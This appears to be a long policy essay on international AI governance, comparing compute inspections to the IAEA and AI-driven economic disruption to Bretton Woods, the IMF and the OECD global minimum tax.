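Later work concentrates on large computing sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that many of the ideal technical checks don't exist yet, but that physical inspections of data centres could often take their place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks for sites with thousands of advanced chips. Some rely on security features in the chips or on separate monitoring devices, and others on people, such as whistleblowers. With several independent layers, a violator who evaded one might still be caught by another. The paper borrows the IAEA's distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one. Inspectors in Iraq had checked the buildings the country declared, but Iraq had left most of its nuclear programme out of the declaration.

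*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and using satellite and energy data to look for undeclared sites, much as the power supply at Tarmiya revealed the plant there.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes phasing in inspections, starting with trial visits to only the largest data centres. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips for tampering with the monitoring equipment, without learning what the chips were computing. If a site had 100,000 chips and its owner had tampered with 1,000 of them, an inspector who checked 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%.

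### Chips can be counted, but models can be copied

Advanced chips are reasonably easy to track because only a few factories make them and a large group of them uses as much electricity as a town. A trained model is harder to track because it is a computer file of numbers called weights. If somebody steals 8 kg of plutonium, the plant's stock falls by 8 kg, but the owner of a copied model still has the original, so no accounting system would show a loss. Some developers also publish their weights for anyone to download. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing is courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

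Supporters of inspection can reply that inspectors would watch the production of new models, as the IAEA watches the production of nuclear material and doesn't try to recover every bomb design. A copied model also needs chips to run, so a company could not replace a million claims clerks with a stolen model on a few computers. The reply is therefore fairly strong for the economic transition, but it is much weaker for a criminal who needs the model only once, to plan an attack.

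Progress in AI would also make any fixed threshold go out of date. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of gains in training efficiency implies that if a model needs 100,000 chips today, an equally capable one would need about 11,000 in two years. An agency would then have to inspect many more sites or let models of that ability go unchecked. In contrast, the IAEA has used the same quantities for uranium since 1980, because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. An AI agency could keep its workload manageable by always inspecting only the largest sites, but smaller sites could then train dangerous models without inspection.

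Another objection is that AI is a general commercial product. Banks, hospitals and film studios may all rent the same kind of chips, and companies would worry that inspectors might pass their secrets to rivals. The IAEA already deals with a similar problem because nuclear power is also an industry, and its statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets. Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors are a closer parallel because they regularly visit ordinary commercial factories, including some in the United States and China.

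AI's commercial value would make an inspection agreement harder to reach and enforce, even with confidentiality rules. Most countries lost little income by giving up nuclear weapons, but a strict limit on AI could cost a country much of its future growth. Its government would therefore be more tempted to cheat and would want a larger reward for agreeing to inspections.

### Inspecting the strongest countries

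The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty largely exempted the countries that already had the bomb from inspections. An AI agency that exempted the United States and China in the same way would miss most of the leading developers. Great powers have resisted inspectors before. Soviet objections to inspections held up arms control for years, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, aerial photographs and other intelligence instead.

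The Soviet position did change. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors visit each other's bases, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. That took decades of negotiation, and neither country had to give up a profitable industry. A right to inspect may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that no member had ever done so.

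*The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that AI moves much faster than diplomacy and that the industry could capture its own inspectors. The IAEA's history supports the worry about speed, since the agency opened in 1957 and took 40 years to adopt the Additional Protocol. A useful agency is unlikely to exist in time for Korinek's aggressive scenario unless it starts small, for example with voluntary visits to a few data centres, and expands later.

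### Restricted models and "trusted partners"

In June 2026 the United States showed how much power it has over access to AI. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time, on 9 June. Four days later the company announced that it was closing users' access to both models because the US government had told it to keep foreigners out on security grounds, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) ("G7 leaders promise closer cooperation on artificial intelligence"). Cybersecurity experts feared that Mythos, which is very good at finding software flaws, could also help attackers.

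Leaders at the G7 summit in Évian the following week discussed an exemption for "trusted partners". The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* reports that these could be countries or companies, and that delegates raised the idea with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It also reports that partners would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. Diplomats described the scheme anonymously, and one said no statement about it was expected. The leaders' joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets.

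Like the IAEA, the scheme would give partners access to a powerful technology, but no reported version required them to accept inspectors or limit their own AI development. The IAEA's statute also forbids it to attach political conditions that conflict with the statute, whereas Washington could choose its partners for any reason and drop them at any time. Macron argued that this would also hurt American companies because nobody would buy American AI that might be switched off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

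Nuclear inspection also began with agreements between pairs of countries. In the 1950s the United States supplied reactors to its partners and inspected them itself, and in the 1960s it began handing those inspections to the IAEA. A trusted-partner arrangement for AI models could develop in the same way if the United States asked each partner to prove that it was guarding the models properly, then let an international body do the checking. But the United States, which makes the models, would not be inspected, just as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require it to accept nuclear inspections.

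Macron expected wider access within weeks, but no formal scheme seems to have followed. In November Anthropic made a successor, Fable 5.2, generally available and invited cybersecurity and biomedical organisations to apply for Mythos 5.2. Access therefore depends largely on a company's own rules, which a government can override.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China would not be a trusted partner, so any limit on AI that covered both superpowers would need a separate agreement. In 2024 President Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to fire nuclear weapons. Little cooperation followed until May 2026, when Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly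 to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested they could also share experience of managing AI's effects on society, including on youth employment.

Officials held the first dialogue by late September, when Xi visited Washington. The two governments then agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold further talks in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. If an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that it was not a deliberate attack, but the other side could not use it to check the explanation. Trump also ruled out slowing down or sharing more. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

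The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a more general account, saying Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

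Voice of America reported in November that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. An inspector would need a text that defined a "major military action" and what counted as human involvement, because a person who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute is involved but has little control.

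The two countries are even further from trading access to chips for inspections. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Washington could offer to relax those limits in return for inspections of Chinese data centres, but Beijing would probably demand inspections of American ones too. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Florida.

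## Finance ministries, the IMF and the Bretton Woods comparison

Inspectors at data centres could check how fast each country was developing AI, but they would have no say over who receives the income from it. That is a matter for finance ministries, which deal with each other through the G7, the G20 and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Some people want new rules for AI as ambitious as those agreed at the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, which founded the IMF.

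### How a saving in Leeds becomes a loss in Manila

Suppose Calder Mutual, the imagined insurer in Leeds, pays a call centre in Manila £2 million a year and replaces it with an American AI service that costs £500,000. Calder's profit rises by £1.5 million, and Britain's 25% corporation tax takes £375,000 of that. The United States can tax whatever profit the AI company makes on the contract. The Philippines loses £2 million of export income and the taxes on the call centre staff's wages, leaving it with less money to help the workers who lost their jobs. Call centres and other outsourced office work earned the country about $38 billion in 2024 and employed some 1.8 million people.

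Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, worked out when a labour-saving technology leaves a whole country poorer. Stiglitz is a former chief economist of the World Bank. In their model, the world produces goods from capital K and labour L according to Y = K^α × L^(1−α), and workers receive the share 1−α of the income. Rich countries own the capital, while a poor country has only workers, who make simple goods such as textiles for export. A labour-saving invention raises α, which reduces the workers' share.

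As a hypothetical example, suppose world output is 100, labour's share is 60%, and there are two units of capital per worker. If an invention cuts labour's share to 50%, the formula gives an output of 107.2. Workers' income falls from 60 to 53.6, and capital owners' income rises from 40 to 53.6. If everyone lived in one country, its government could tax the owners, compensate workers for their loss of 6.4, and still leave the owners 7.2 better off. But a poor country that supplies a third of the workers sees its income fall from 20 to 17.9, and it has no capital owners to tax.

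Wages don't always fall in this model. If the world had more than about six units of capital per worker, wages would rise because the increase in output would more than offset the fall in labour's share. Higher returns also encourage investment, and Korinek and Stiglitz show that when capital and labour are the only inputs, wages normally end up higher than before. But workers may never catch up if land or minerals become scarce, or if skilled workers gain what unskilled workers lose. A textile worker living near subsistence also can't wait 20 years for the investment to arrive. Energy-saving AI could similarly harm countries that depend on oil exports.

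Governments have little experience of compensating people in other countries. Korinek (2024) points out in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that no established global institution redistributes income between countries on a large scale. Foreign aid comes closest, at about 0.3% of rich countries' national income in 2024.

Some poorer countries are gaining for now because they make the hardware. IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva said in October 2026 that the investment boom could add 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points to growth in emerging Asian economies such as Thailand, according to Khaleej Times' *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%* (2026). But she said in a speech the week before that the boom "largely bypasses most others", according to The Standard's *AI 'widening economic inequality', IMF boss warns* (2026). Thailand's gain also depends on companies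 continuing to build data centres at this pace, while call centre contracts lost to software probably won't come back.

### What the 1944 conference built

Forty-four countries sent delegates to Bretton Woods in July 1944 to avoid a repeat of the 1930s, when governments had devalued their currencies and raised tariffs to win trade from each other. Members agreed to fix their exchange rates against the US dollar and to change them only to correct a serious imbalance. The United States promised to exchange other governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. The IMF would lend to countries that ran short of foreign currency, and the World Bank would lend for reconstruction and development. President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971 and the fixed rates collapsed within two years, but the IMF and the World Bank survived.

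The British economist John Maynard Keynes had proposed something closer to compensation. His plan would have charged interest to countries with large trade surpluses as well as to those with large debts, giving both a reason to correct the imbalance. The United States expected to have the biggest surplus and refused. The conference produced rules and loans instead, and when western Europe ran short of dollars in 1947, the IMF and the World Bank were too small to cover the shortage. In 1948 Congress approved the Marshall Plan, largely because American leaders feared the spread of communism, and the plan gave away about $13 billion over four years.

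The three-week conference at Bretton Woods is also a poor guide to how long it takes to build an international monetary system. British and American officials had been drafting plans since 1941, the IMF made its first loans in 1947, and most western European currencies became convertible only at the end of 1958. The Soviet Union attended the conference but never joined the IMF.

### How the IMF works now

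Each member of the IMF has a quota, which depends roughly on the size of its economy. The quota sets how much the country pays in, how much it can normally borrow and most of its voting power. The United States has about a sixth of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them on its own.

IMF economists review each member's economy, usually once a year. They visit the finance ministry and the central bank, then send a report with advice to the IMF's executive board. A government that isn't borrowing from the IMF can ignore the advice. The IMF's founding agreement obliges members to supply economic data, but not in enough detail to reveal the affairs of individuals or companies. IMF economists could therefore ask the US government for total exports of AI services, but they have no right to Anthropic's sales figures for the Philippines.

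The IMF has more influence over borrowers, because it pays out loans in instalments and can stop if the government doesn't meet agreed conditions, such as a smaller budget deficit. In 2025 the Philippines had a quota of about $2.8 billion and could normally borrow up to twice that, $5.6 billion, in a year. If AI wiped out a quarter of its outsourcing income, the country would lose $9.5 billion a year, and the loan would cover about seven months of the loss. The IMF can lend more in exceptional cases, but the country would have to repay the money, generally within ten years. An IMF loan suits a country whose exports will recover, but would work badly for one whose main advantage, cheap office labour, had gone for good. The IMF would usually require a smaller deficit just as more people needed benefits.

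### "A Bretton Woods for algorithms"

Senior US officials, leaders of developing countries and the heads of the UN and the IMF have all called for a "new Bretton Woods moment", according to the Carnegie Endowment's *What Is Bretton Woods?* (2024). They mean very different things by the phrase, and most are thinking of the world economy in general.

*Toward a New Multilateralism for AI* (2025), an essay from the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, suggests that future stability may require a "Bretton Woods for algorithms". It builds on a lecture that Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, a former finance minister, gave at the IMF in October 2025. According to the essay, Tharman wants the United States and China to manage their dependence on each other through shared safety standards, reciprocal access to research and open channels for governing AI across borders.

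These are rules about technology, closer to the proposed technology stability board than to the IMF. A plan that took the comparison literally would need a fund with quotas, rules for when countries could draw on it, and a country rich enough to contribute most of the money. In 1944 that country was the United States, which also wanted foreign customers for its exports. It might have a similar motive now if AI companies' growth depended on buyers abroad, but its government shows no sign of seeing it that way. In the lecture *An Era of Possibility*, Tharman (2025) said multilateralism was weaker than at any time in 80 years, or roughly since Bretton Woods.

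Finance ministers struggled to agree on a name for AI when the IMF's steering committee met in Bangkok in October 2026. The United States pressed other members to write "superintelligence", according to Știrile ProTV's *FMI avertizează asupra riscurilor economice globale* ("IMF warns of global economic risks"). The committee settled on "advanced intelligence technologies". Its statement treats them as a source of investment and financial risk, and as a subject for IMF analysis and advice, according to Arab News' *The battle to define AI is really a battle for power*. That allows IMF economists to raise AI in their yearly reviews. They could, for example, test each country's tax revenue against Korinek's three scenarios, which would be most useful to governments without their own modelling teams.

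### The IMF's figures on AI and jobs

The IMF already publishes a good deal about AI. Its AI Preparedness Index, from June 2024, scores 174 economies on digital infrastructure, skills and labour-market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India* lists some of the scores, which run from 0 to 1:

| Country | Score |
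|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.80 |
| Denmark | 0.78 |
| United States | 0.77 |
| China | 0.63 |
| India | 0.49 |
| Bangladesh | 0.38 |

A single score can hide an important weakness. If the four areas count equally, a country with 0.9 in three of them and 0.4 in labour-market policy would score about 0.78, the same as Denmark. The United States ranks near the top even though its states took weeks to pay emergency benefits in 2020.

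When the index came out, Melina (2024) wrote in *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge* that AI could endanger 33% of jobs in advanced economies, 24% in emerging economies and 18% in low-income countries. These figures might reassure a minister in a poor country more than they should, because they are based only on the jobs people do there. They leave out the loss that Korinek and Stiglitz worry about, in which a country's exports fall in price because factories elsewhere have automated.

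*Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, January 2026), a study by IMF economists, used millions of online job advertisements to find where employers had begun asking for AI skills. Advertisements that asked for these skills offered higher pay, but the spread of AI skills did not raise overall employment. In occupations that AI could largely take over, employment was 3.6% lower after five years in regions with high demand for AI skills than in other regions. Some of this gap may have other causes, because regions with high demand for AI skills tend to be unusual in other ways. Online advertisements also over-represent professional jobs, especially in poorer countries, where many people find work informally.

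In October Georgieva was more optimistic and called AI's net effect on jobs positive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *IMF-World Bank Meetings Focus on Global Risks and Potential Benefits of AI* (2026). But she was counting service jobs that the investment boom supports. Many of these pay badly, and she regretted that young people who would once have had office careers were serving coffee. She also warned that AI may shrink governments' revenue by moving income from labour to capital, as The Straits Times' *IMF chief alarmed at 'slow-moving tsunami' of AI for jobs* reported. Governments have recently tried to work together to tax mobile capital.

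### The 15% global minimum tax

In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. They negotiated through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which had been working on tax avoidance since 2013. The rules apply to groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million, and the EU and several countries outside it began using them in 2024.

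Suppose a German company earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 5%. It pays 5 there, and Germany collects the 10 needed to reach the 15% minimum. If Germany hadn't adopted the rules, other countries where the company operates could collect the 10 between them. The low-tax country can also collect the 10 itself through a domestic top-up tax, and then no other country may. Because the company will pay 15 in any case, the low-tax country has a strong reason to do this without a treaty forcing it to raise its rate.

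The rules also contain an allowance for real activity. Once a transition period ends, a company can exclude profit equal to 5% of its payroll plus 5% of the value of its buildings and equipment in a country. The allowance was meant to leave room for tax breaks that attract factories. But a $10 billion data centre with a few dozen staff would qualify for almost as large an allowance as a factory of the same value, and could shelter up to $500 million of profit in its first year.

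### The exemption for American companies

The United States never adopted the rules, and on his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the agreement had no force there. Congress then considered a tax on investors from countries that collected top-up taxes from American companies, but dropped the idea after the G7 reached a deal that June.

On 5 January 2026 the 147 countries and jurisdictions in the negotiations put the deal into effect with a "side-by-side" package. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, the package exempts multinationals with American parent companies from the two rules that let other countries collect the missing tax, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026). The justification was that US law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough, as Mayer Brown's *OECD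 Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) explains. The text never mentions the United States, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Pillar Two side-by-side arrangements*, and any country with similar taxes can apply. RSM noted that only the United States qualified on the day of the announcement.

American law taxes low-taxed foreign profits, but it does so based on a company's average tax rate across all foreign countries. If an American company earned 100 in a country that taxes it at 5%, and nothing elsewhere abroad, the United States would collect about 8 of the 10 needed to bring the tax up to 15%. If the company also earned 100 in a country with a 25% rate, its average foreign rate would be 15%, and the United States would collect nothing.

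| Parent company's country | Does the low-tax country have its own top-up tax? | Who collects the missing 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes | The low-tax country |
| Germany | No | Germany |
| United States | Yes | The low-tax country |
| United States | No | The United States, in part, or nobody |

IPS Journal overstates the damage when it says the minimum tax "unravelled" when Trump withdrew. Ireland, where many American technology companies book profits, has had its own top-up tax since 2024 and can still charge it to them. The package explicitly protects such taxes, and the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026) presents them as the main defence for developing countries. Milin and Georges of the FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax havens, judged in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*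 that the deal was better than abandoning the tax. Negotiators will reassess the deal by 2029, according to Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026).

It's still a discouraging precedent for taxing AI. The United States, which has the most leading AI companies, won an exemption by threatening retaliation, after eight years of negotiation and four more of legislation. If AI profits grew as fast as some forecasters expect, it would have even more profits to protect.

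Even an intact minimum tax would do little for a country that only buys AI. If an American company serves customers in Ghana from a data centre in Virginia, with no office in Ghana, Ghana usually can't tax the profit. The same OECD talks produced a separate plan to let customers' countries tax a quarter of the largest companies' profits above 10% of revenue. For a company with $100 billion of revenue and $30 billion of profit, that would have been $5 billion. A country with 1% of the company's sales could have taxed $50 million of that and, at a 25% rate, collected $12.5 million. The plan needed American ratification and never took effect.

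Korinek and Stiglitz favour a broader version, in which a formula would divide all of a company's worldwide profits between countries. They warn that a formula based only on sales might disadvantage developing countries, whose people buy less. Critics of the side-by-side deal expect tax reform to move from the OECD to the UN, according to Regfollower. Governments there hope to finish negotiating a tax convention in 2027, but the United States walked out of the talks in February 2025.

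### Sharing evidence and rehearsing a crisis

Finance ministries have found it easier to cooperate when none of them has to give up revenue. On 31 August 2026 John Healey, the British Chancellor, announced at a G20 finance meeting in North Carolina that Britain planned to open its AI Economics Institute to the other G7 countries. The plan covers "information and evidence sharing where it is in our interest", according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*.

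Evidence from other countries could help settle whether AI or high interest rates slowed the hiring of young Americans. The Bank of Japan kept its main rate below zero until March 2024, so if Japanese firms that adopted AI in 2023 also stopped hiring beginners, interest rates would be a much weaker explanation. British and Japanese statisticians could each run the same analysis on their own country's payrolls and share the results without exchanging tax records, provided they first agreed on what counts as adopting AI.

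The G7 finance ministries have also agreed to simulate AI-driven cyberattacks on the financial system and use the results to revise their emergency manuals. Satsuki Katayama, Japan's finance minister, announced the exercises in October during the IMF meetings in Bangkok, according to The Indian Express. Banks may take part. The ministries don't plan to rehearse mass job losses or a collapse in tax revenue.

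Finance ministries could easily rehearse their response to an economic crisis caused by AI. An exercise might start with American payroll tax receipts falling 10% in six months and the Philippines asking the IMF for a loan. Two G7 members then announce a tax on AI computing, and the largest AI company threatens to withdraw from both countries. Ministers would learn within a day or two which decisions need a parliament's approval and whom to call in the other capitals. Bank supervisors already run exercises like this, and governments could hold one every year for less than the cost of a summit.

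Countries can share evidence and rehearse more easily than they can share revenue. Britain offered access to its Institute less than three months after opening it, without legislation, whereas the minimum tax took more than a decade and lost its most important participant. Agreeing on evidence could also make a later tax deal easier, since countries can't divide AI profits until they know roughly how large the profits are and where the customers live.

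### The case that this is too little

G7 countries are home to many of the companies that sell AI and many that save money by buying it. India and the Philippines, which do much of the rich world's outsourced office work, aren't members. Britain has promised to share evidence only where that serves its own interest, and nothing obliges any government to act on what it learns. Speaking in Bangkok, the Bank of Canada's governor, Tiff Macklem, compared AI with freer trade. He said both produce an overall gain but create winners and losers, and that without a system to help the losers "you get a backlash". Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American program for workers who lose their jobs to trade, shows how badly even a single rich country can do at helping them.

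Poorer countries can take some steps without international agreement. A country can adopt its own top-up tax to collect the missing 10 before another treasury does. It can also charge value-added tax on AI subscriptions that its residents buy from abroad, as many already do with streaming services. The IMF already advises governments on setting up such taxes. Value-added tax would raise little from AI that companies use, though, because businesses can generally claim it back.

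Neither tax would raise any money for the call centre workers in Manila. The buyer of the new service is in Leeds and the seller is in the United States, so the Philippines has no sale and no profit to tax. Even the OECD's abandoned plan would have given it nothing from that contract, because the plan allocated taxing rights to the countries where customers are. Some of the workers will find other jobs, and the government can borrow for a while, but only a transfer from another country could replace the lost income directly.
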